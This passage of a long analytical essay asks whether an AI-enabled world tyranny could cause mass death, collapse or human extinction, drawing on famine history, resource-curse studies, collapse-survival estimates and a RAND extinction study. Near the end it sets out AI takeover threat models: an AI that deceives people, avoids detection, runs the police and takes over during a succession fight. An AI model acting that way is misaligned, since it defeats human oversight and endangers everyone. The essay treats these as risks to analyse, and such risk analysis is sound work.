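Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. Among provinces that grew the same amount of grain per person, more people died and the state took more grain where ethnic Ukrainians made up a larger share of the population. If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, the death toll in Ukraine would have been 92 percent lower. The records do not give the ethnicity of the dead, so this is an inference from regional differences. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine, and historians still disagree about his intentions. But the size of the harvest explains little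 about who died, which makes it difficult to blame the weather.

AI would affect these two kinds of famine differently. A ruler with good satellite data could see a failed harvest within weeks, which might have saved many people in China. In Ukraine, the same technology would have helped the state find hidden grain and catch people at the border.

### Famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a major famine. Newspapers report hunger early, and governments that ignore it lose elections. India is his best example. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed 2 to 3 million people under British rule, and India has had no comparable famine since independence, despite several severe droughts.

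Bangladesh is a harder case for Sen. It had an elected government in 1974, when a famine killed 27,000 people by the official count and as many as 1.5 million by the highest estimates. A defender of Sen can reply that the country was barely a democracy, since the ruling party held almost every seat in parliament and set up a one-party state a few months later. That's fair, but if any country that has a famine is no longer counted as a democracy, Sen's claim can't be tested.

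Dictatorships can also avoid famine. China remained a dictatorship after its famine ended in 1961 and has not had another. Meng and colleagues attribute this to smaller harvest failures, lower grain collections, imports, and the end of the most extreme farm policies. They also note that over 60 percent of the 20th century's famine deaths happened in non-market economies, including China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. Those countries were dictatorships too, so we can't easily separate the effect of censorship from that of state control over food. Sen's claim is best read as saying that a free press and elections make famine much less likely. A regime that used AI to suppress both would remove that protection, but it might still manage the food supply competently or leave it to the market.

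### What made the killing stop

Foreign armies ended the killing in Cambodia and Nazi-occupied Europe. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, after repeated Khmer Rouge raids across the border, and captured the capital within two weeks. There is little reason to think either regime would soon have stopped by itself. German planners had expected to starve tens of millions of people in the Soviet Union to free up food for Germany, and the Red Army was the main reason they could not carry out the full plan.

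In China, other leaders changed course while Mao stayed in office. Liu Shaoqi, Mao's deputy, visited his home province in 1961 and saw the famine. That year, the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves, and began to import more grain than it exported. Mao punished Liu for his independence during the Cultural Revolution, and Liu died in custody in 1969. This kind of correction requires senior people who can find out what is happening and dare to act on it, and AI surveillance of the elite would make both harder.

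The need for workers has sometimes restrained rulers, but not reliably. By early 1942, about 2 million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German captivity, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. Germany was running short of labour by then, so it began putting prisoners to work, and their death rate fell. Yet in the same year it murdered Jewish workers whom its army and factories wanted to keep. In the Congo, an international campaign led by the journalist E. D. Morel helped force Leopold to hand the colony to the Belgian state in 1908. Worries about labour came later, and in 1924 a Belgian colonial committee warned that the native population might disappear and leave a desert.

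The Soviet famine is a small precedent for how machines might make a state less dependent on its people's labour. Markevich and colleagues found that grain production recovered much sooner than the population did, and their data suggest that the government sent extra tractors to make up for the missing workers. The tractors reduced the harm that the deaths did to the state. But most of the tractors arrived after the deaths, so they don't show that Stalin would have spared the peasants if he had been unable to replace them.

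All these regimes also ruled only part of the world, a limit that a world government would not have. China had between a fifth and a quarter of the world's population in 1959, and even the highest estimate of its famine deaths is about 1.5 percent of humanity.

Suppose a world government did what the Khmer Rouge did and killed a quarter of today's 8.3 billion people. That would be the worst event in history by a huge margin, and about 6.2 billion people would still be alive. At the rate at which the Nazis killed Europe's Jews, around 2.8 billion would be. If the regime repeated the Cambodian death rate n times and nobody had children, the number of survivors would be:

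8.3 billion × 0.75ⁿ

After five rounds, about 2 billion people would remain. It would take 80 rounds, or roughly 300 years at the Khmer Rouge's pace, to bring the population below one. No real regime would follow this formula, and the Cambodian rate might have been higher had Vietnam not invaded. Still, the calculation shows that repeating the worst known tyrannies on a larger scale would not come close to causing extinction, which would require a different kind of killing.

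### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove rulers' reasons to look after people. In their view, states and companies invest in ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government builds schools and roads partly so that its citizens will produce more it can tax. Once AI does nearly all the work, that investment no longer pays, and people who can't earn a living have to rely on charity.

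Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect governments to live on taxes from AI companies, but they put more weight on what rulers gain by keeping people healthy and educated. They call the problem the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. In the simplest version of the mechanism, given in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a ruler can pay foreign contractors to extract the oil and spend the proceeds on security forces, with no help from most of the population. Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be stronger because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its offices and army, while AI could do that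 work too.

Drago and Laine mostly describe neglect. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) give the best reason to think that the same incentives could lead to killing, in *Strategic Mass Killings*. They built a mathematical model of groups fighting over a country's wealth and tested it on data about countries and ethnic groups. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarised, institutions restrict how the winners can divide the money, and labour is unproductive. Killing members of a rival group leaves fewer people to share with, and the killers lose little if the victims' labour produced little. The data supported the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds.

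AI could make the first and last of these conditions worse, by producing great wealth without workers and by making most people's labour nearly worthless. That is a serious reason to fear genocide in a divided country that gets rich from AI. But in this model people kill to get more for their own group, so they have a strong reason to keep that group alive.

### Generous and brutal oil states

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, show that not all rulers who live on oil money neglect their people, so the intelligence curse doesn't work automatically. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely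 poor.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolution. Left-wing movements threatened to overthrow Oman's ruler in the 1960s and 1970s, and the government fought them while also winning people over with public services. The same pattern appears across countries. Oil states that faced an organised mass movement trying to take over the central government had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that didn't. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did revolutionary movements in countries without oil, which had less money to spend. The sample is small, and the result holds only for left-wing movements, which were the most likely to demand redistribution.

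Some rulers who needed few workers still provided for people because they feared them, but AI could reduce that fear as well as the need for workers. Drago and Laine argue that surveillance and armed drones would let a government spot and defeat nearly any revolt, and that a ruler who has bought people off can always go back to repression. Oman is some evidence against the second point, because the services continued even though the left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. That risk would deter a ruler much less if AI could identify opponents before they organised.

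A ruler who fears conflict also has to share wealth generously. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that sharing a large portion of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small portion can trigger it. A ruler who doesn't fear conflict lacks this reason to share.

Norway is the most hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. So although it is a good model for a democracy that wants to share the wealth from AI, we can't learn much from it about what happens once D has occurred and a tyrant controls that wealth.

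Equatorial Guinea is a better guide, and even there the government has neglected its people without exterminating them. The population has roughly tripled since large-scale oil production began in the mid-1990s, partly through immigration, although the government needs few of those people. The country's worst killings happened before it had any oil income, under Francisco Macías Nguema, who ruled from 1968 to 1979 and killed tens of thousands of its roughly 300,000 people.

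### From neglect to the death of everyone

A rich automated economy could feed everyone for a small share of its output. If it costs $1,000 a year to keep a person alive, keeping all 8.3 billion people alive costs $8.3 trillion, about 7 percent of what the world produces now. In an economy ten times as large, it would be less than 1 percent. Even a fairly selfish ruler might pay that to avoid trouble or to be admired. But the low cost wouldn't protect people from a ruler who wants them dead. The peasants who starved in Ukraine had grown their own food, and most would have survived if the state had taken less of it.

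A ruler who is indifferent to people does not necessarily want to kill them. Leopold, Stalin and Mao wanted rubber and grain from their subjects, and people died because the state took their food or their time and punished those who resisted. A ruler with enough machines would not need peasants' grain. AI could therefore remove one motive for mass killing as well as one motive for restraint, a point that the comparison with oil states can obscure. People the ruler ignored could keep farming and trading with one another, but those living in cities or on land the ruler wanted for industry would be in more danger.

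Rulers also have families and supporters, and the supporters have families too. A dictator who planned to kill everyone would threaten the people best placed to stop the killing. The dictator would also have to defeat rival governments, which have weapons and want to protect their populations. These are strong reasons to expect survivors, but they don't show how many there would be, and a ruler's inner circle might number only a few thousand.

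Mass death under a tyranny would therefore lead to extinction only if somebody with worldwide reach tried to kill everyone, including their own side, or used a weapon that they couldn't confine to their victims. The second seems more likely. A regime might release an engineered virus after vaccinating its supporters and then find that the virus had mutated, or two tyrannies might fight a nuclear war that neither expected to be so destructive. Extinction would then result from a mistake or a war, and oppression would have contributed by giving such weapons to people whom nobody could restrain.

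Rulers have occasionally turned on their own side. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and power supplies, and told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, that he need not worry about what the German people would need to survive. Speer and many local officials obstructed the order, so much of what Hitler wanted to destroy survived. If AI systems had controlled those sites and obeyed only Hitler, nobody might have been able to refuse. Even then, he would have wrecked only Germany. To kill everyone, he would have needed a weapon that could reach the whole world, which he did not have.

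## Whether a collapse could end in human extinction

A worldwide collapse would probably leave many people alive. The last factor in the chain, P(X | D and C), is the chance that the survivors then all die out. Rodriguez's 2020 essay, which she calls a first step, is still the fullest attempt to estimate it. She spent at most ten hours researching any one question, and less than an hour on some. She asked only whether everyone would die within about a generation, and deliberately left out a later second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation.

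### Three disasters of increasing size

Rodriguez considers three disasters and assumes that each of them brings down civilisation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 percent | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 percent | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, a temporary change of climate | Fairly unlikely |

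In Rodriguez's first case, which might be a pandemic, four billion people would still have the whole world's farms, roads and power stations, so she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, the food in shops and warehouses could feed billions of people for a year at most, and she expects violent fights over it. Perhaps 10 to 100 million people would survive the fighting. The remaining food might then last them between a year and a decade or more. She calls this time the grace period, because people could use it to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Many wouldn't need to learn, since between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming.

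One reader of the essay thought this far too pessimistic, arguing that half the workforce could run the better half of the world's farmland and oil wells, and that food production per survivor did not collapse after the Black Death. Another reader replied that workers in a severe pandemic might stay at home for fear of infection, stopping vital industries even though enough people were alive to run them.

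In the second case, a nuclear war fills the upper atmosphere with soot. Temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only by 5 to 10°C in much of the Southern. Rodriguez expects mass starvation but thinks farming could continue in New Zealand and Australia, and possibly in parts of South America and central Africa. The cooling would last ten years at most. She estimates that lethal fallout would cover no more than 7.5 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Her estimate of the number of long-term survivors ranges from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions.

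The third case, such as a war with both nuclear and biological weapons, adds the danger that survivors would be too scattered to have children with one another. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest number of people who could repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000, provided there are enough of both sexes. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. But rivers, roads and abandoned cities would draw them together. Rodriguez thinks droughts, storms and disease would probably reduce the survivors to tens of thousands but not to zero.

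A group below the minimum might still survive, because the main danger is inbreeding, which harms a population but does not always destroy it. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from a population of roughly 350 in the Middle Ages. They have high rates of several inherited diseases, but now number about 10 million.

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. That threshold is very uncertain, but even 80,000 is far below today's population of 8.3 billion. If the fall of a world tyranny killed 90 percent of people, a second disaster would have to kill 99.99 percent of the survivors to leave about 80,000.

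### Many groups of survivors, and one shared cause

Rodriguez supports her judgement with a simple calculation. Take 8 million survivors living in n separate groups, and assume that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

0.99ⁿ

That probability is about 0.03 percent with 800 groups of 10,000 people, 45 percent with 80 groups of 100,000, and 92 percent with 8 groups of a million.

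The last two figures are high because they apply the same 99 percent chance of dying out to much larger groups. A group of 100,000 people could split into ten groups of 10,000. If each of those has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all ten do is about 90 percent, and the chance that all 80 large groups die out is again 1 in 3,000. The 45 percent figure assumes that 100,000 people together are no safer than 10,000, which Rodriguez does not find plausible.

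Independence is the more serious problem, as she acknowledges. Let c be the probability of a shared cause that kills every group, wherever it lives. The chance of extinction is then:

c + (1 − c) × 0.99ⁿ

| Groups | No shared cause | c = 1 percent | c = 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.03 percent | 1.03 percent | 10.03 percent |
| 80 | 45 percent | 45.3 percent | 50.3 percent |
| 8 | 92 percent | 92.4 percent | 93 percent |

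With 800 groups, a 1 percent chance of a shared cause makes extinction about 30 times as likely, and almost all of the risk comes from that chance, c. Adding more groups hardly helps, since the total risk can never fall below c. The shared cause also accounts for most of the risk with 80 groups if each is assumed to be slightly less likely to die out. If each has a 90 percent chance of dying out, which is the most Rodriguez would accept even for groups of 10,000, the chance that all 80 would die out independently is about 1 in 5,000.

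A shared cause could lead to extinction without killing everyone by itself. If a long winter raised each group's chance of dying out from 90 to 99 percent, the chance that all 80 groups would die out would rise from about 0.02 percent to 45 percent. Most of the argument about extinction therefore depends on whether anything could kill every group of survivors at once, or weaken them all.

Rodriguez expects most dangers to be local, such as a poisoned well that kills one village or a hurricane that hits one stretch of coast. With little travel, infections would spread slowly. But some dangers would be much harder to escape. In November 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, described a "saturating" pathogen that multiplies in the environment and threatens people, animals and plants. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules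 would be mirror images of those in natural life. They warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. Moving to a remote valley would give little protection if either organism could live in the soil there.

A world ruled with AI could also make survivors' fates less independent than Rodriguez assumes. If every region used the same few kinds of seed, one crop disease could threaten them all. A regime that had moved scattered villagers into towns to watch them more easily would leave fewer isolated communities. The reader who thought she was too gloomy also wrote that the danger of extinction from war comes mainly from future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon, and billions of drones that hunt survivors, even in bunkers. Such drones could destroy groups that had nothing else in common, but only while something kept them charged and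 repaired.

### Lost skills and damaged systems

In the 1840s, more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, in a region where Inuit lived by hunting. In 1861, the explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian outback, where local people knew how to prepare nardoo, an edible plant that slowly depletes the body of vitamin B1 if prepared incorrectly. Fit, well-supplied people can evidently starve where others have lived for thousands of years.

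Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have matches, knives, plastic bottles and libraries. She searched a best-selling survival handbook for the facts that could have saved such explorers and found nearly all of them. This check is useful, but hungry survivors would have to master the skills, not just read about them. She argues more convincingly that subsistence farmers already have the skills, and she expects more than 50 million people to be able to carry on without global infrastructure.

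That answer may not hold for a collapse late in this century. If machines had grown nearly all the world's food for two or three generations, few subsistence farmers or plough animals might remain. So the automation that Kulveit and colleagues describe could make extinction more likely after a collapse, even if it kept everyone well fed until then. A ruler who neglected the countryside might raise this risk less than one who modernised it, because neglected villages would keep growing their own food.

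The transition might also be worse than we would expect from the survivors' skills. One reader pointed out that desperate people could hunt useful animals to extinction, and that modern crops may yield less than traditional ones without fertiliser and pesticides. If there was too little food for everyone, sharing it equally could mean everyone starved. Storing some of it securely for a smaller group would avoid that, but the same reader doubted that its defenders could hold off everyone else.

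Another worry is that the modern world is so tightly connected that its parts would fail together. Manheim argues in a paper on systemic existential risk that a certain type of complexity leads to fragility, and that this fragility may be inevitable in a technological society. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which people played the head of a power company supplying ten cities. Some could move spare power between cities, which let them keep smaller reserves. In simulations, their companies were 35 times as likely as the others to black out all ten cities at once.

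This is good evidence that efficient systems can fail together, and Kemp expects a global collapse to be much worse than past ones for similar reasons. But it is more relevant to P(C | D) than to extinction. Once the grid has failed and trade has stopped, another blackout can't harm a village that grows its own food. A collapse mostly destroys the connections that spread it, so the survivors' later troubles should be more independent of each other than the failures that caused the collapse.

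### A second disaster and a long wait

Rodriguez thinks survivors who can barely feed themselves are unlikely to use nuclear or biological weapons. That is reasonable for the first months, but over decades, as a reader objected, some groups would regain the ability to use them, perhaps long before anyone had restored treaties, courts or a reliable chain of command. Many would also want revenge for billions of deaths. A partial collapse could be more dangerous in this respect than a total one, because some weapons and the means of delivering them would still work.

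If a tyranny collapsed, the remnants of its forces would probably hold the weapons. Those forces might also have bunkers, fuel and stored food, and be used to killing people who disobeyed. They would be a terrible danger to their neighbours but would find it hard to reach survivors on other continents.

Natural disasters are a smaller threat unless survivors take very long to rebuild. Jehn (2024) divides the history of civilisation into three transitions, from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, then to a pre-industrial society, and then to an industrial one, and stresses that any estimate of how long survivors would need for each is very rough. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated in 2019, from how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural disasters have probably had less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping it out in any one year. At that rate, survivors who took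 10,000 years to rebuild would face a risk of about 1 percent. But they would also face dangers left by the old civilisation, such as a hotter climate or an engineered disease, and we can't estimate those risks from the record of early humans.

Rebuilding might also be harder the second time. According to *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a Happier World video summarising part of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, 80 million survivors would put the population back to its level in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to copy and books to read. They would probably industrialise again, perhaps over several centuries. The main obstacle is that people have already burned much of the coal that is easy to mine. If a tyranny lasted for centuries and used up the rest, survivors of its collapse would be worse off than survivors of a collapse today, though solar panels, scrap metal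 and old dams might replace some of the coal.

### How past populations recovered

Hiroshima belonged to a country that could rebuild it, and it regained its pre-war population about a decade after the atomic bomb. Rome had lost the empire that fed it and took some 1,400 years to exceed its ancient peak. Rome is the better comparison for a worldwide collapse, because nobody would have help from outside, but even Rome was never completely abandoned.

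*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) makes a more systematic comparison, using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites in 16 regions as a rough measure of population over the past 30,000 years. It identifies 154 downturns, half of which lasted longer than 98 years. The population measure fell by more than half in about a third of them, and most downturns ended before it had returned to its old level. Populations that had downturns more often withstood them better and recovered faster.

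Riris and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated trouble learn to cope with it. If so, a regime that kept life stable for centuries could leave people badly prepared for its fall. But cause and effect could also run the other way, since a population that recovers quickly can soon suffer another downturn. People in these regions could trade with neighbours or move away, and newcomers could settle where others had died. The study is therefore encouraging about regional disasters, but it includes no case in which every region declined together for the same reason.

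Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, used a computer simulation to model ten possible futures over 1,000 years. One of them, "Big Brother is Watching", is a centralised authoritarian society that is short of resources. It first collapses after about 200 years and collapses nearly ten times in all, more often than any of the others.

The inputs largely explain the result. This society starts with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year, so it would run out after 333 years even without a disaster, and it has a 0.3 percent chance of one each year. After a collapse, it lies dormant for 40 years and restarts with 60 units, 15 percent of its original stock. Those last 50 years at most, so the next collapse comes within about 90 years. Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit a story and did not measure them. A scenario in which everyone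 holds power but the starting stock is just as small collapses about seven and a half times, which suggests that scarcity contributes more to collapse than tyranny does.

The simulation also can't show whether a collapse would cause extinction, because the program always restarts civilisation afterwards. It is most useful for identifying what to protect, because in most of the scenarios that collapse, the outcome depends mainly on how fast a society uses up its resources and how much of them it gets back after each collapse. If the authoritarian society could restart with 80 percent of its resources, they would last up to 267 years at a time. A tyranny that stripped the land or destroyed libraries would therefore continue to harm survivors long after it fell.

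Haydn Belfield summarised his chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk, from the book *How Worlds Collapse*, in a comment on the video by A Happier World. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be unrecoverable, but that we can't rule out either. He considers it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. That question is pressing if a tyranny collapses, because the people with the best shelters and weapons might be the old rulers' guards. Survivors could then repopulate the Earth under a similar regime, and the lasting harm would be an unrecoverable dystopia.

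### What would have to be added to a collapse

Losing government, trade and electricity would probably not kill everyone, so extinction would require something more. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) considers only disasters that could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it for three weapons.

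Nuclear weapons did not meet the test. The world has about 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to make all farmland radioactive. Even if aimed at the places with the most to burn, they would put up less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. In one of the worst published estimates, Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, though other modellers expect much less soot. But five billion deaths would leave over three billion people alive, well above the number in the second case that Rodriguez considers.

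The team could not determine whether an engineered disease could cause human extinction. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes the study's conclusion as "we cannot rule out the possibility". A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would shut themselves off. But Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. Someone or something would then have to find and kill the people who had avoided infection.

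Deliberate heating of the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave habitable places near the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Scientific American, a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The study called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about. A world government that owned the chemical industry could hide the factories more easily than a company could, but it would have no obvious reason to make the planet uninhabitable for its own leaders.

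The three weapons are more dangerous together. According to the study, as quoted in The Sociable, a pathogen might not need to kill over 99 percent of people if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. The study adds that even a population large enough to recover could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Rodriguez set aside this later risk, which is the main reason to treat her judgements as too low for the whole of P(X | D and C).

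The study found extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless somebody was trying to cause it. This counts against the idea that a tyrant would destroy humanity by accident, for example with a virus that mutated after its release. It doesn't rule out extinction through a series of accidents, since a war could leave a few million survivors and an escaped disease could later spread among them. But each further accident would have to reach nearly everyone who survived the earlier ones.

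An AI system outside its ruler's control is the other possible addition. The study concluded that such a system would need four things to kill everyone:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

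The last condition is a serious obstacle today, because the electricity supply would fail soon after the engineers who run it died. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had overstated how hard it would be for an AI to cause human extinction. It argued that once humanity has lost control, an AI could order part of the population to kill the rest, as rulers have done in past genocides, with no limit on how long this took.

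The reply is right that an AI with secure control could wait until it had robots to replace its engineers. But it assumes that humanity has already lost control for good, and the RAND study examined the step after that. Past genocides killed only part of humanity, and people would have much less reason to obey once they realised they were next.

### Tyranny and engineered disease

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who left for the United States in 1992, said the programme had kept about 20 tonnes of smallpox for military use, although specialists doubt some of his claims. The Soviet government had itself proposed the worldwide campaign that eradicated smallpox, and it donated huge amounts of vaccine.

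In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory at the time. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak ended by itself. If the disease had been contagious, the same secrecy could have delayed warnings to other countries by weeks.

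In 1971, smallpox infected ten people in the Soviet port of Aralsk and killed three of them, probably after a weapons test on a nearby island. The regime sealed off the town and vaccinated nearly 50,000 people within about two weeks, but it did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization. The quick response protected Soviet citizens, but the secrecy could have endangered people in other countries.

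Democracies have made such weapons too. The United States had a biological weapons programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969. The year before, thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and the press and Congress had made the testing of such weapons a public scandal. British laboratories have also let viruses escape, and a photographer at Birmingham's medical school died of smallpox in 1978. Democracies differ mainly in what happens afterwards. Britain held a public inquiry within months, while the Soviet public waited 13 years for an admission.

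So tyranny probably makes dangerous biological research easier to hide and harder to stop, though we can't tell from one secret programme by how much. Soviet leaders had a rival superpower, which they suspected of cheating on the treaty too. A world government would have no foreign rival, but it might still want a disease to use against rebels.

FAS and FLI's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for American policymakers, warns that AI could help chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons to spread. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the common reassurance that making such weapons takes practical skill that nobody can learn from written instructions. They give the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The example is only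 suggestive, because building a bomb is different from making a virus.

A dictator already has trained biologists, so AI's advice might matter less to a state than to an amateur. AI could matter more by reducing the number of people a state needs. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed so many people that some eventually defected and described it. If 50 loyal scientists with AI could do the same work, the secret would be much safer, and there would be fewer people who might refuse to release the pathogen.

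### Tyranny and nuclear war

Established democracies have almost never fought one another. Researchers disagree about why, and some credit trade or American alliances more than democracy. If democracy is the cause, a world of many tyrannies would lose this protection. By the V-Dem Institute's figures, about a quarter of all possible pairs of countries are two democracies.

Dictatorships also differ in how often they start international conflicts. Jessica Weeks found in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that dictators whom no elite could restrain started more of them than democracies did, as did military juntas. Civilian regimes in which party leaders could punish the dictator were no more aggressive than democracies. AI could remove this restraint, because a party leader who no longer needs the party's officials or generals has less to fear from them after starting a disastrous war.

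Over a long tyranny, a small difference in the yearly risk of nuclear war makes a large difference to the total risk. If the chance is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 39 percent. At 1 percent a year, it is 63 percent. Nobody knows the true figures. A secure world government would remove the danger of war between states, but it could still split in a civil war, with each side holding part of the arsenal.

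AI could also make nuclear escalation more likely. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways this could happen when AI is used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems. The RAND study also considered governments deliberately giving AI a part in launch decisions, and false data leading people to believe they are under attack. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Although he served a dictatorship, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, used his own judgement and reported a false alarm. A ruler who replaced such officers with software to ensure obedience would also lose people who might doubt a computer's warning.

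### Tyranny and control over AI

A dictator has strong reasons to keep AI under control, since a disobedient system would threaten the dictator first. Many dictators have guarded against their own armies by dividing them. Saddam Hussein, for example, built up separate forces that watched one another, and a ruler could likewise have AI systems from rival laboratories monitor one another. A world government would also have no competitors, so it could develop AI slowly.

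But dictators who divided their armies accepted that this made them weaker, and a ruler with strong enemies may not want weaker AI. An engineer who found that the police system was deceiving its operators would also have to tell a ruler who depended on the system, and might go to prison for sabotage. In a free country, the engineer could take the evidence to a newspaper, a court or a rival company.

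A tyranny would also have given its AI much of what is on RAND's list of four things. To rule with few people, it would have connected AI to weapons, power stations and factories, built machines that needed little human maintenance, and taught the population to obey orders that came through a screen. The AI would still need a reason to kill everyone, and a ruler would be unlikely to give it one on purpose. But Bales worries that AI could more easily take over a weakened society, and that worry applies strongly to the collapse of such a regime. If the ruler died and the generals began to fight over the succession, an AI that already ran the police would need to defeat only a few divided people, because the rest of the population would have no weapons to stop it.

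## Whether AI could make a tyranny permanent

A tyranny that never collapses could still be an existential catastrophe, because it could become an unrecoverable dystopia. The best-known totalitarian regimes of the 20th century did not last nearly long enough for that. Caplan asks whether their short lives were "inherent or accidental" (chapter extracts, Econlib 2005). He thinks totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk if it is short-lived by nature, but if those regimes ended quickly by luck, later rulers could learn from history and prolong their rule indefinitely.

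### Defeat and succession

Caplan finds two main reasons why past totalitarian regimes did not last. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. In the Soviet Union and China, the founding tyrants died and their successors softened the regime. Caplan thinks those successors lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state therefore faces a dilemma, because it needs heirs who believe in the system but will fall dangerously far behind its rivals unless it lets its future leaders learn from them.

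Caplan gave a different explanation in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*. Revolutions bring ruthless true believers to power, but an established regime attracts cautious careerists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. Caplan counts Mikhail Gorbachev among the careerists. By the time Gorbachev saw how dangerous his reforms were, only mass murder could have saved the regime, and he was too squeamish for that. One reader suggested that dictators also get rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as themselves, so nobody like them is left when they die.

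If successors soften because they envy free countries, that cause would disappear under a totalitarian world government, or if every government were totalitarian. If they soften because of the kind of person who rises in a settled regime, this could still happen in a world without free countries.

A regime with nuclear weapons may not need AI to avoid military defeat. No invader has overthrown a nuclear-armed government. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan remarks that North Korea's rulers can ignore world opinion because no one invades a nuclear power. That is slightly too strong, since Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

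North Korea is also the hardest case for Caplan's account of succession. Caplan thinks hereditary rulers are the most likely to give up power peacefully, but the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed on power twice, next door to a rich and free South Korea. Even Kim Jong Un, who went to school in Switzerland, has not given up power.

### How modern dictatorships end

Caplan bases his argument on a handful of regimes. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers all 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. When an autocratic leader lost power, the regime ended only about 45 percent of the time, and another autocracy followed more than half of those endings. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy.

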